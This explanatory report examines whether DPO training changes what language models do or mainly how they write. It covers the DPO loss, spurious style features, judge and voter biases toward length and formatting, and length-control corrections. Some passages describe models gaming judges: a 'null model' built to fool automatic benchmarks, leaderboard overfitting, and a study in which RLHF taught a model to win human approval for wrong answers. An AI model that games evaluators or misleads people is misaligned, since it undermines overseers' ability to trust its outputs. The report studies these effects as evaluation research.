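# Does preference optimisation change what language models do, or mainly how they write? Evidence from models trained with DPO

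## How DPO trains a model, and what would count as a change of behaviour

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, with one answer in each pair labelled better than the other. Training makes the better answer more likely relative to the worse one. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) presented DPO in *Direct Preference Optimization* as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which was used to train GPT-4 and other chat assistants of the time.

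Models usually win more head-to-head comparisons after DPO, but people disagree about why. An answer can win because it is correct and the other is wrong, or because it is longer, better laid out or friendlier. If length and layout explain most of the wins, DPO has mainly taught models to write in a way that judges like, and a higher win rate is weak evidence that a model is more accurate or safer.

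### The training sequence

In pretraining, the first stage, the model processes an enormous body of text and adjusts its internal weights to get better at predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one). It learns facts, languages and some skill at reasoning, but it still only continues text. Given a question, it may answer or it may add more questions, as a web page might.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) turns this into something like an assistant. Developers collect prompts with good answers and train the model to imitate the answers.

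Preference optimisation usually follows, using preference pairs, which are two answers to one prompt, one chosen and one rejected. People often find it easier to pick the better of two answers than to write a good one, which was part of the original appeal. The labeller who makes this choice is now usually another language model. In RLHF, developers first use the pairs to train a separate network, the reward model, to score answers as the labellers would. They then use reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce answers that score highly. DPO trains the language model directly on the pairs, without a reward model or reinforcement learning.

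### The loss

Like most RLHF, DPO assumes that comparisons follow the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952:

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are two answers, $r(x,y)$ is a hidden score for an answer's quality, and $p$ is the probability that a judge prefers $y_1$. The function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. When the scores are equal, $p$ is 0.5, and when $y_1$ scores one point higher, $p$ is 0.73.

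RLHF looks for the model with the highest average score, minus a penalty for drifting away from the model it started as. A setting called beta ($\beta$) fixes the strength of the penalty. This problem has an exact solution on paper:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Here $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that a model gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$. The subscript "ref" marks the reference model, a frozen copy of the starting model, which is normally the SFT model. $Z(x)$ is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. So the ideal model can give the same answers as the SFT model, but each answer's probability is multiplied by a factor that grows with its score.

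Rafailov and colleagues turned the equation around, so that it gives the score in terms of the probabilities: $r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$. $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible answer and hopeless to compute, but it depends only on the prompt. Bradley-Terry uses only the difference between two scores for the same prompt, so $Z(x)$ cancels. Put the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, where the ideal model stood, and the loss for one pair is

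$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\right]\right)$$

where $y_c$ is the chosen answer, $y_r$ the rejected one, and $\theta$ the model's adjustable weights. Training changes $\theta$ to bring the average loss down. Each logarithm in the brackets is a log-ratio: above zero if the answer has become more likely than it was at the start, below zero if it has become less likely.

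In an example with beta set to 0.1, the trained model and the reference model start out identical, so both log-ratios are 0, the modelled preference is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. Some steps later, the chosen answer has a log-ratio of +2 (about seven times as likely as before) and the rejected answer has −3 (about a twentieth as likely). The gap of 5, multiplied by beta, gives a margin of 0.5. The modelled preference rises to $\sigma(0.5)$, or 0.62, and the loss falls to 0.47. The pair now has less influence on training, because the gradient weights each pair by one minus its modelled preference, and this pair's weight has fallen from 0.5 to 0.38. Pairs that the model still ranks the wrong way round get the largest weights.

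With beta at 0.01, the same two log-ratios produce a margin of 0.05 and a loss of 0.67. The gap between the log-ratios would have to be ten times as large to bring the loss down to 0.47. In this sense, a small beta holds the model loosely to its reference. Rafailov and colleagues tried beta values from 0.05 to 5 in one experiment. *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues, 2026) uses 0.01, 0.02 and 0.04 in its main grid.

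The loss depends only on the gap between the log-ratios of the chosen and rejected answers. Log-ratios of −1 and −6 therefore give the same loss as +2 and −3, even though in the first case the chosen answer has become less likely and probability has moved to answers outside the pair. Researchers call this likelihood displacement.

### Anything that separates the pairs can lower the loss

The formula does not include the reason the chosen answer won. Suppose a labeller picks an answer because its arithmetic is right, and the answer also happens to use bullet points. Making either correct arithmetic or bullet points more likely lowers the loss on that pair. If chosen answers use bullet points more often than rejected ones across the dataset, DPO can train the model to use them whether or not any labeller cared about them.

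Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, work this out for a simplified model that scores an answer by a weighted sum of its features. Some features are core, meaning that the preference really depends on them, and the rest are spurious. The DPO margin is then a core part plus a spurious part, and the loss depends only on the total. A spurious feature can gain weight because chosen answers simply have more of it, or because it tends to come along with a core feature and inherits some of that feature's predictive power. Both are facts about the population that the pairs come from, so collecting more pairs of the same kind does not help. (A neural network is not a weighted sum of tidy features, so this is a guide to what can happen in one, and how much of it does happen is a matter for experiment.)

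In *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026) studied a cheap way of making preference pairs, in which a large model writes every chosen answer and a small model from the same family writes every rejected one. Any difference in how the two models tend to write then predicts which answer is labelled as chosen. If the large model uses bullet points in 80% of its answers and the small one in 30%, a classifier that checks only for bullet points will identify the chosen answer 75% of the time.

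For two such pairs of writers, Curci and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell chosen from rejected answers to school mathematics problems. It used formatting features, excluding length, and did not assess the mathematics. It scored 83% for one pair and 100% for the other, on a measure where guessing scores 50%.

Curci and colleagues also ran DPO on a small SFT model, OLMo 2 1B, with the usual kind of data (several writers, and a language model as judge) and with single-pair data for the same prompts. The usual data raised the model's average score on four benchmarks by 4.80 points, while the single-pair data lowered it by an average of 0.14. They attribute the difference to the formatting shortcut. The training curves are consistent with this, since models ranked the single-pair data correctly far more often without improving on the benchmarks. But the two datasets also differ in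 who decided the labels, and the experiment did not vary formatting alone, so the explanation is likely but has not been shown.

Mahadik and colleagues trained models of five sizes with many combinations of beta and learning rate. The combination with the lowest loss on held-out pairs was never close to the best on other tests, and at the smallest size it was the worst on chat tests. A low DPO loss means that the model can distinguish chosen responses from rejected ones, but it does not show what the model uses to distinguish them.

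### Style and behaviour

Style here means the features of an answer that can change while its claims, decisions and correctness stay the same, such as length, layout and tone. Behaviour means what the answer does, such as getting the result right, following the instruction, refusing, or taking a stance. Suppose a model is asked whether people use only ten per cent of their brains. The reply "No, that's a myth" differs only in style from three friendly paragraphs under a heading that reach the same verdict. It differs in behaviour from a "yes", even one with a similar layout.

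Style and behaviour are not always easy to separate. A longer answer may contain two further facts, which changes its content as well as its style. Adding a hedge such as "probably" changes the claim as well as the tone. And if the user asked for exactly three bullet points, supplying them is following an instruction, which is behaviour. This last case matters because some of the best-known tests of instruction-following check format.

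Most arguments for the style reading go back to *LIMA* (2023), in which Zhou, Liu and colleagues proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis. It holds that a model acquires its knowledge and capabilities almost entirely in pretraining, and that alignment teaches it which formats to use when talking to users. If so, a small number of examples should be enough to align a model. They trained a pretrained model with 65 billion parameters on 1,000 carefully picked prompts and answers, then had people compare its answers with those of other assistants on 300 test prompts. The judges rated its answers as good as or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases, and as good as or better than those of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF, in 65%.

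LIMA's result was striking in 2023, but the model was trained only with SFT, so there is no model before and after a preference stage to compare. The DPO paper appeared in the same month. Comparing LIMA with DaVinci003, which it beat, does not isolate the effect of RLHF either, because the two also differ in their pretrained models and data. Zhou and colleagues showed that a little SFT can greatly improve a strong pretrained model, but not whether a preference stage would add anything further, or what kind of change it would make. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) makes a similar criticism of this whole line of work, arguing that showing simple methods can align a model to some degree does not show that alignment is superficial.

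The word "formats" also fits one of LIMA's own results poorly. The training set contained 13 examples of how to handle toxic or malevolent requests. On ten test prompts with malicious intent, the model responded safely to six. The pretrained model surely contained enough information to recognise the other four as harmful. But whether to help with a harmful request is a decision, which is far from the usual meaning of "format". Part of the trouble is that the hypothesis never defines its terms. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) points this out and offers a definition.

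### Three views of what DPO does

The view that DPO mainly changes style extends Zhou and colleagues' hypothesis about SFT. They proposed that during SFT the model "learns the style or format for interacting with users", which exposes abilities it already had. On this view, DPO trains the model's style further, and its higher win rates come largely from judges who like that style.

Rafailov and colleagues describe their purpose as controlling behaviour, which means selecting the model's "desired responses and behavior" from its very wide knowledge and abilities. They give two examples. A model should know about a misconception that half of all people believe, but it should not assert the misconception in half of its answers. A coding assistant needs to understand common programming mistakes in order to fix them, but when asked for code it should write good code, even though good code is rare.

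Both of these views place the knowledge in pretraining. The formula for the ideal model is consistent with that, since it only reweights answers that the reference model could already produce. Evidence that DPO adds no new knowledge would therefore not help decide between them. They differ on the model that used to repeat the misconception and now corrects it. By the definitions above, that is a change of behaviour, even if the model already had every fact involved from pretraining.

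The third view is that neither answer holds for DPO in general, because the result depends on what the pairs contrast. In Curci and colleagues' experiment, the same SFT model trained with the same loss gained an average of 4.80 points or nothing, depending on who wrote the answers. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) argues for pairs that differ in as few respects as possible, because they leave fewer accidental differences for the model to learn. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) attributes most of the effect to the quality of the chosen answers and gives the rejected ones a smaller role. Both papers hold that the data matters most, but they disagree about which property of it matters.

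### What to ask of the evidence

The most direct test of the style view is to hold style equal and check whether the gain remains. Researchers can estimate what the win rate would have been if both answers had been the same length, or they can build training pairs in which style doesn't indicate which answer is preferred. Controlling for length alone is a partial test, because the answers can still differ in layout and tone.

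Ground-truth benchmarks don't use a judge. A mathematics problem has a known answer, so a wrong response scores zero however friendly it is. The two kinds of test can give different results even within one experiment. When Mahadik and colleagues tuned DPO for a model with 4 billion parameters, a learning rate of 4 × 10⁻⁷ did best on the chat tests, which a language model judged, and a rate five times higher did best on the fixed benchmarks. Someone who tunes for win rate may therefore not get the most accurate model available.

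A change of behaviour should also carry over to prompts unlike those in the training pairs. In an early test of this, Rafailov and colleagues trained models with DPO and RLHF on summaries of Reddit posts, then had them summarise news articles. GPT-4 compared the results with reference summaries. The DPO model won 36% of its comparisons and the RLHF model won 26%. They reported no figure for the SFT model on the news articles, so the test compares DPO with RLHF but doesn't show how much of DPO's improvement over SFT carried over.

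The easiest mistake in measuring DPO's effect is choosing the wrong baseline. Comparing a finished assistant with its pretrained model credits DPO with everything that SFT did. The fair comparison is with the checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) from just before DPO. Mahadik and colleagues made that comparison for their 4-billion-parameter model and found a gain of 176 points on Elo, a rating computed from wins and losses. That gain corresponds to winning about 73% of the time. However, the worst combinations of beta and learning rate left the model below its SFT checkpoint and roughly 295 points behind the best, so one run with one group of settings is weak evidence about DPO.

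### DPO in 2026, and where the evidence comes from

DPO is no longer the default for open models, as it was in 2024, but some recent models still use it. Lambert's *Lecture 6*, from his course on post-training, lists Olmo 3, SmolLM3, Nemotron 3 and LFM2 among those trained with DPO or a close variant. Lambert, who worked on Olmo 3, thinks DPO will get a developer to a "good/solid model" but not to the best one, and that most laboratories have the engineers to use methods that can achieve more. Some open recipes now skip DPO. *Rufus-Air* (2026) uses reinforcement learning instead, so that the training signal acts on the model's own answers rather than a fixed set of pairs. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes going straight from SFT to reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), on a Swiss open model, places DPO after reinforcement learning, as the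 fourth of five stages. The SFT model is the wrong baseline for measuring the effect of DPO in such a recipe, because reinforcement learning has also changed the model in between.

Comparing a model before and after DPO requires both checkpoints, which companies with closed models do not release. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that among closed models, the effect of a training stage cannot be separated from other differences between the models. Researchers therefore use open model families, of which there are few. The fake-citations study uses two sizes of Tülu 3 and one of OLMo 2. *Coopshift* (2026) covers seven families, four of which have a DPO checkpoint (OLMo 3, SmolLM2, Zephyr and Tülu 3). *Not X, but When* (2026) covers five, but only Tülu 3 and OLMo 2 have one.

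Much of the stage-by-stage evidence on DPO comes from the Tülu and OLMo models, which one organisation, the Allen Institute for AI, built with related recipes. Most of them are small by current standards. *Not X, but When* also suggests that findings about style, at least, may not carry over to commercial assistants. It tracks a construction that has become a writing tic in Mandarin. Commercial models used it between 2.4 and 8.7 times per 10,000 characters, against 0.9 for human writers. Ten of the twelve open checkpoints stayed below 0.5, so a study of open models alone would have suggested that the tic is very rare.

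## What judges and voters reward when they compare answers

Most claims that DPO improved a model rest on comparisons in which a person or another language model reads two answers and picks the better one. The meaning of a high score therefore depends on what influences those choices.

### From choices to scores

The Arena, a public website that opened in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, lets any visitor type a prompt, compare answers from two anonymous models, and vote for one or declare a tie. It uses the Bradley-Terry formula, as DPO does, but gives each model a single score instead of scoring each answer. It chooses the scores that best match all the votes together, because counting wins would favour models that happened to be paired with weak opponents.

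Collecting enough votes on a new model takes weeks or even months, according to *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (Zheng, Pang and colleagues, 2024). That is too slow for researchers comparing a dozen training runs, so most use automatic substitutes. One of these is AlpacaEval, which *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) describes as a fixed set of 805 instructions. The tested model and a baseline model, GPT-4 Turbo, both answer each instruction. GPT-4 Turbo also acts as the judge and gives a probability that the tested model's answer is better. The win rate is the average of these probabilities, so the baseline scores 50% against itself.

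Arena-Hard works similarly, with 500 questions and an older GPT-4 as the baseline. The judge first writes its own answer, then compares the two answers on a five-step scale from "A is significantly better" to "B is significantly better". It judges each pair twice, once in each order, because judges tend to favour whichever answer comes first. A Bradley-Terry fit turns the resulting 1,000 judgments into a score.

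Tests scored by model judges are a natural choice for work on DPO, which trains on preferences. They are also cheap and rank models much as Arena voters do. *Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues, 2024) lists ten papers that involve preference optimisation. Four of them, all from 2024, report only results from model judges in the main text. These four include the papers that introduced SimPO and KTO, two well-known alternatives to DPO.

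Agreement with the Arena is a good argument for a benchmark only if Arena votes measure what one cares about. Feuer and colleagues measured how closely several benchmarks agreed in rating eight leading models, using a correlation on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. Arena-Hard's correlation with the Arena was 0.81, but it was only 0.40 with HELM and 0.51 with LiveBench, two large collections of questions with known answers. HELM and LiveBench correlated at 0.94 with each other. The Arena's human votes agreed with these two tests somewhat better than Arena-Hard did, at 0.68 and 0.65. Eight models are very few for this kind of estimate, and the most accurate model need not be the most pleasant to use. But the figures suggest that pairwise comparisons and fixed tests measure partly different things.

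Developers can also optimise for the leaderboard itself. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta had tested 27 private variants on the Arena before releasing Llama 4. A developer who tests many variants and publishes only the best score will tend to publish a lucky one. Singh and colleagues (some of whom work for Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard) also trained models on varying amounts of Arena data. When they raised the share of Arena data in the training mix from 0% to 70%, the win rate on Arena-Hard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. They interpret this as overfitting to the Arena, but some of the gain could be real improvement at the things Arena visitors ask for, and a benchmark built from Arena prompts can't separate the two. The same doubt applies to a DPO run whose preference pairs resemble the test.

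### What moves a judge's verdict

Feuer and colleagues wanted to know which qualities of an answer drive the judge's decision. They rewrote the Arena-Hard instructions so that the judge had to compare the two answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style before giving an overall verdict. Then they checked how closely each model's score on a criterion followed its overall score. The judges were GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

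Style had an average correlation of 0.999 with the overall score, compared with 0.963 for completeness, 0.881 for correctness and 0.727 for safety. Conciseness was only weakly correlated, at 0.114.

The 0.999 is suspiciously high, so it is weak evidence that judges decide on style. The instructions defined style as varied vocabulary, creativity and a friendly tone, with lower marks for long lists, generic introductions and pat summaries. Yet a small fine-tuned model outranked GPT-4 with answers that Feuer and colleagues describe as verbose, didactic and blandly polite. A judge that applied the definition should have marked these answers down. The judge's scores under several headings probably reflected much the same overall assessment of each answer.

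Their own follow-up supports this. They ran a factor analysis, which looks for common causes behind several scores, on 12,000 of GPT-4o's judgments. The scores for correctness, completeness and style all depended about equally on one shared factor. This shows that asking a judge for separate scores doesn't produce independent measurements, so the correlations can't establish that style caused the verdicts.

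Editing the answers is a better test, because the researcher controls what changes. Feuer and colleagues took the answers of their highest-scoring model, a Llama 3 8B model trained with SFT and then DPO, and made several versions of them, each with one kind of change. GPT-4o mini judged each version. Changing one important fact in each answer lowered the model's score by 13%. Rewriting the answers as concisely as possible lowered it by 63%, and making them sarcastic lowered it by 96%. Replacing the vocabulary with a small set of repeated words lowered it by only 8%, even though varied vocabulary came first in the definition of style.

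A judge's strong apparent preference for polite falsehoods over rude truths may partly reflect how greatly the edits differ in size. In the published example, a user asks for help building a chatbot, and the answer runs to several dozen lines. The factual edit reverses only one line, so that it advises the user to format data inconsistently. The sarcastic edit mocks the user throughout, because its prompt asked for jeering and added, "Try to annoy the reader." Many people would reject that answer too. The concise edit is more relevant to this report's question, but its prompt told the editing model to drop "helpful tips" as well as flourishes, so some of the 63% may be a fair penalty for missing content.

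Feuer and colleagues also acknowledge that they used one benchmark, that a language model wrote most of the edits, and that everything was in English. They didn't ask people to judge the same altered answers, so the experiment shows how lenient the judge was about errors but not whether a person would have been stricter.

Some kinds of decoration can lower an answer's score. In another test, Feuer and colleagues added genuine references to a model's answers to make them look more authoritative. The score fell by about half, and the judge often called the citations unnecessary.

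### When the wrong answer is better presented

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tested whether style outweighs correctness for reward models, the networks that score answers during RLHF. For most prompts, GPT-4o wrote both the right answer and the wrong one, so a reward model couldn't succeed just by recognising the stronger writer. Each answer came in a short version, a detailed plain-text version, and a detailed version with Markdown formatting (headings, bold type and lists). The reward model had to score the right answer above the wrong one in all nine pairings of these versions.

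In one of their examples, a reward model gave a score of 4.48 to a correct sentence linking Schrödinger's cat to quantum superposition. It gave 4.47 to the same sentence with "superposition" changed to "entanglement", which made it wrong. Adding a vague clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics raised the wrong sentence's score to 4.66, above that of the correct one.

The table gives the percentage of pairs that four of the models ranked correctly. Guessing would score 50%.

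| Model | Right answer longer or more formatted | Both in the same style | Wrong answer longer or more formatted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward 8B | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 81.0 | 71.4 | 56.1 |
| Tülu 2 DPO 13B | 86.9 | 66.7 | 37.7 |
| SOLAR 10.7B Instruct | 57.5 | 67.6 | 69.4 |

Skywork-Reward had the highest average score of the nearly 40 models in the study, but it did worse than guessing when the wrong answer had the richer style. In mathematics, its accuracy in that condition was 28.4%.

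The last two rows matter most for DPO because they show chat models trained with DPO, not separate reward models. Liu and colleagues scored each answer by its log-ratio, which comes close to measuring directly what DPO trained the model to favour. Tülu 2 had learned something about content, since it ranked 66.7% of pairs correctly when the styles matched. But it had also learned such a strong preference for length and formatting that it ranked the wrong answer higher in most of the pairs where that answer had more of them. SOLAR showed the opposite pattern and did best when the right answer was the plainer one. A preference for long, formatted answers is therefore common but doesn't follow automatically from the DPO loss.

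Tülu 2 had also learned more about content in some areas than in others. Averaged over all the styles, it correctly ranked 85.4% of safety pairs, in which one response usually answers the request and the other refuses. In mathematics and code it scored about 51%, hardly better than chance. Tülu 2 was ranking answers written by GPT-4o (or, for harmful requests, an uncensored model), so these figures don't show how often it would itself write a wrong answer with good formatting.

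Liu and colleagues compared DPO log-ratios with an ordinary reward model trained on the same preference pairs. The log-ratios were more accurate on all four datasets, by 2 to 5 percentage points, but they still scored only 57.5% to 62.1%. This suggests that the data or the difficulty of the task limits accuracy more than any weakness specific to DPO.

### Correcting for length

Length is the easiest feature of style to measure, and AlpacaEval was very sensitive to it. When Dubois and colleagues asked GPT-4 Turbo to answer in as much detail as possible, its win rate against its own normal answers rose from 50% to 64.3%. When they asked the same model to be concise, the rate fell from 50% to 22.9%.

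Their correction estimates what the win rate would have been if both answers had been equally long. It starts by fitting a formula to the judge's past decisions:

$$p(\text{model wins}) = \sigma\big(a + \phi \tanh(d) + c\,\gamma_x\big)$$

$a$ is the model's general advantage over the baseline, $d$ is the difference in length between the two answers, measured in standard deviations, and $\phi$ is how strongly length affects the verdict for this model. Because $\tanh$ levels off, the tenth extra paragraph counts for less than the first. In the last term, which allows for some instructions being harder than others, $\gamma_x$ is the difficulty of instruction $x$ for the baseline and $c$ is how much that difficulty affects the comparison.

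The second step sets $d$ to zero, which removes the length term, and averages the resulting predictions over all 805 instructions. Suppose that for one instruction the model and difficulty terms add up to −0.4, and the length term is +0.6. The formula then gives the model a $\sigma(0.2)$, or 55%, chance of winning. Without the length term, the chance falls to $\sigma(-0.4)$, or 40%, so the model was favoured only because of length.

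After the correction, the concise and detailed versions of GPT-4 Turbo scored 41.9% and 51.6%, which narrowed the gap between them from 41 points to about 10. The correction also changed the leaderboard. A DPO-trained Mistral model that submitted the best of 16 attempts at each answer had ranked above Claude 3 Opus, with a win rate of 34.9% to Claude's 29.0%. Its answers were on average 28% longer than the baseline's, and after the correction its win rate fell to 30.0% while Claude's rose to 40.4%. Dubois and colleagues report that the biggest falls in rank were among open models that had gone through RLHF, and think it plausible that their developers had been exploiting the judge's preference for longer answers.

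The corrected ranking also agreed better with the Arena's. The rank correlation across 38 models rose from 0.94 to 0.98, although the rise could be chance (p = 0.07). If it is real, the judge was giving length more weight than human voters do. The corrected scores may still reflect style, because Arena voters have stylistic preferences too.

*Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* explains a weakness in the correction. The formula estimates how a model would do with answers as long as the baseline's, but if all the model's answers are much longer, it has to extrapolate beyond the data. The paper suggests that this may have happened in one of its own runs, in which SFT on a stronger model's answers made responses 1,883 characters longer on average. The length-controlled win rate rose by 6.99 points, the second-largest gain among 20 runs. But on one version of MixEval-Hard,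 a test with known answers, the same run gained 2.45 points at best, while another run gained 7.65. A DPO model that always writes long answers would raise the same problem.

A judge can still be manipulated after correcting for length. Zheng and colleagues built a "null model" that answered every instruction with the same irrelevant text, which they had designed to fool the judge. It reached a length-controlled win rate of 86.5% on AlpacaEval and a score of 83.0 on Arena-Hard. Ordinary DPO is unlikely to produce anything similar by accident, so this result is more a reason to distrust leaderboard entries from unknown developers than to discount DPO's gains.

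### Correcting for layout and tone

The Arena's operators made a similar correction to the human votes in August 2024, in a post that first appeared as LMSYS's *Does style matter?*. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added four style terms to the Bradley-Terry formula:

$$p(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma\big(s_A - s_B + w_1 z_1 + w_2 z_2 + w_3 z_3 + w_4 z_4\big)$$

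Here $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the two models' scores, and each $z$ is the difference between the two answers in one feature: length in tokens, number of headings, number of bold passages, or number of lists. The weights $w$ measure how much each feature sways voters. The fit estimates them together with the model scores, so that $s_A$ and $s_B$ no longer include the effect of the four features.

The differences are relative. For length, the formula divides the difference by the combined length of the two answers, so a gap of 20 tokens gives 0.02 for answers of 500 and 520 tokens, but 0.33 for answers of 20 and 40 tokens.

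Length had by far the largest weight, and the formatting features had small ones. With these features controlled for, GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini, two small models that had ranked surprisingly high, dropped below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B rose. Human voters therefore also reward length, enough to change the order of well-known models. Other leaderboards have since adopted similar controls. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes controls for length, Markdown and even loading time.

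Li and colleagues fit one set of weights to all the Arena votes, whereas AlpacaEval's formula has a separate length weight for each model. A model that only writes long answers is therefore less of a problem for the Arena, because votes on other models help to estimate the effect of length. But this approach depends on extra length swaying voters equally whichever model wrote the answer, which is doubtful because some models add explanation and others add padding.

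A deeper objection to style control is that length can be part of quality. Li and colleagues give the example of a reasoning problem, where a worked explanation makes an answer both longer and better. If DPO teaches a model to work through such problems step by step and it gets more of them right, its answers will also be longer, and the correction will attribute some of its wins to length and discount them. A model's score can therefore drop after style control even if the model has improved. The score can also overstate improvement, because it still includes the effect of any style feature missing from the formula.

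In 2025, LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* added tone and the number of emoji to its ranking formula. Gemini 2.0 Flash classified tone on a five-step scale from very negative to very positive. After this change, Grok 3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell in the ranking, and Claude 3.7 rose. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time.

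Very negative answers also beat neutral ones in 54% of cases. The Arena team thinks this comes from visitors who ask a chatbot to "roast" them and then prefer a model that does. Such votes reward following an instruction, but a regression on tone can't separate them from votes that reflect a general liking for strong feeling. All of these analyses are also observational, because nobody gave voters the same content in different styles. Li and colleagues said they hoped to run randomised trials, which would give much stronger evidence.

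### Do people approve of answers because they are right?

In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji had crowd workers, experts and language models compare deliberately flawed answers. Answers with factual errors got better ratings than answers that were too short or contained grammatical mistakes. Wu and Aji then had evaluators rate several qualities separately, without merging them into one score. This noticeably improved the language models' evaluations, particularly on factual accuracy. The crowd workers' evaluations did not improve significantly, even though human votes are valued partly because people might notice errors that a language model misses.

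Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) report a more alarming result in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, though they trained their models with PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm common in RLHF, rather than DPO. In one version of the experiment, the reward model was trained on Arena votes. The language model answered questions about long stories and argued for its answers, and people had three minutes to decide whether each answer was right. After RLHF, the people judging approved 9.4 percentage points more of the answers, while the share of correct answers barely changed. They accepted 70.2% of the wrong answers, up from 46.7% before RLHF.

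A 2026 re-analysis, ICLR Blogposts' *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the original training code cut the stories so short that in about 87% of cases the model could not have worked out the answer, and that the reward model was not given the stories at all. Neither model had much chance to learn which answers were correct, so training could reward little besides persuasive argument.

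The re-analysis repeated this version of the experiment with the full stories, a newer model and step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during RLHF. When the re-analysis cut the stories again but kept the other changes, the model learned little beyond guessing, so access to the full stories made a large difference. The re-analysis did not repeat the human study or the other versions of the experiment, which included a programming task.

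Wen and colleagues' result is therefore poor evidence that normal preference training makes models misleading. Their human ratings still show that people short of time can approve of more of a model's answers when it has become no more accurate. The training signal in their experiment contained almost no information about correctness. Preference pairs for DPO could have the same defect if the labeller could not check the answers and chose whichever looked better.

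### What a higher win rate says about DPO

If a model beats its own SFT checkpoint more often than not, on the same prompts and with the same judge, DPO has changed its answers in a way the judge prefers. For requests such as a wedding speech or advice on a difficult conversation, the judge's preference may be the best measure available, and a friendlier or clearer answer helps the person who asked, even though the change may be only one of style.

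If most of the gain survives length control, and the two models' answers overlap in length, then length alone is unlikely to be the cause. If the gain disappears, someone has to read the answers to find out whether the extra length was padding or useful explanation. (Developers can also curb length during training, which avoids some of this guesswork.)

Win rates are also harder to interpret when similar judges label the training data and score the test. In *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, GPT-4 Turbo chose or wrote the preferred answers for several of the training sets, and it is also AlpacaEval's judge. DPO on such pairs teaches a model the labeller's preferences, including any bias towards long or cheerful answers, and the benchmark then rewards answers that match them. A high win rate here is good evidence that DPO met its training objective, but it does not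 show whether the answers became more accurate. To measure accuracy, Feuer and colleagues also ran models through tests with known answers before and after DPO.

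## Longer answers and how much of the gain they explain

Length control adjusts a win rate after training. Researchers have also changed the training itself, so that a model learns from the same pairs without writing longer answers, and then checked whether it still improved. This test is more direct because a judge reads actual short answers, so researchers don't have to estimate how well a judge would have rated them.

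### Small differences in the data, large ones in the answers

Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) were the first to study the problem in DPO, in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*. They trained Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, on two sets of human preferences, one covering Anthropic's conversations with an assistant and the other short summaries of Reddit posts. The answers people preferred were slightly longer on average in both sets. In the conversations, chosen answers averaged 79.6 tokens and rejected ones 75.7, a difference of about a twentieth of a standard deviation, which is far too small for a reader to notice. In the summaries, the averages were 37.9 and 35.2.

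After DPO, the models wrote answers that were on average about twice as long as before, well outside the usual range of lengths in the training data. Answers were longest at the smallest values of beta, which constrain the model least to stay close to the reference model.

Most of this growth came early. In a run on the conversations with beta at 0.1, answers became almost twice as long as the SFT model's within the first tenth of a pass through the data. The win rate also peaked at that point, and afterwards only the length and the distance from the reference model kept growing. The original DPO paper had reported that training on this dataset stops helping after a few hundred steps. Park and colleagues suspect that the model quickly learned to write longer answers, which GPT-4, the judge, rated more highly, and then failed to learn anything subtler.

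### A penalty for each extra token

Their remedy goes back to the RLHF objective and charges the model a small cost, $\alpha$, for every token it writes. If $|y|$ is the length of an answer in tokens, training now looks for the highest average of $r(x,y) - \alpha|y|$, minus the usual penalty for drift. The ideal model becomes

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{\,(r(x,y) - \alpha|y|)/\beta}$$

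and solving for the score gives $r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x) + \alpha|y|$. As before, $Z(x)$ cancels, and the new loss differs from DPO's by one term:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\right] + \alpha\big(|y_c| - |y_r|\big)\right)$$

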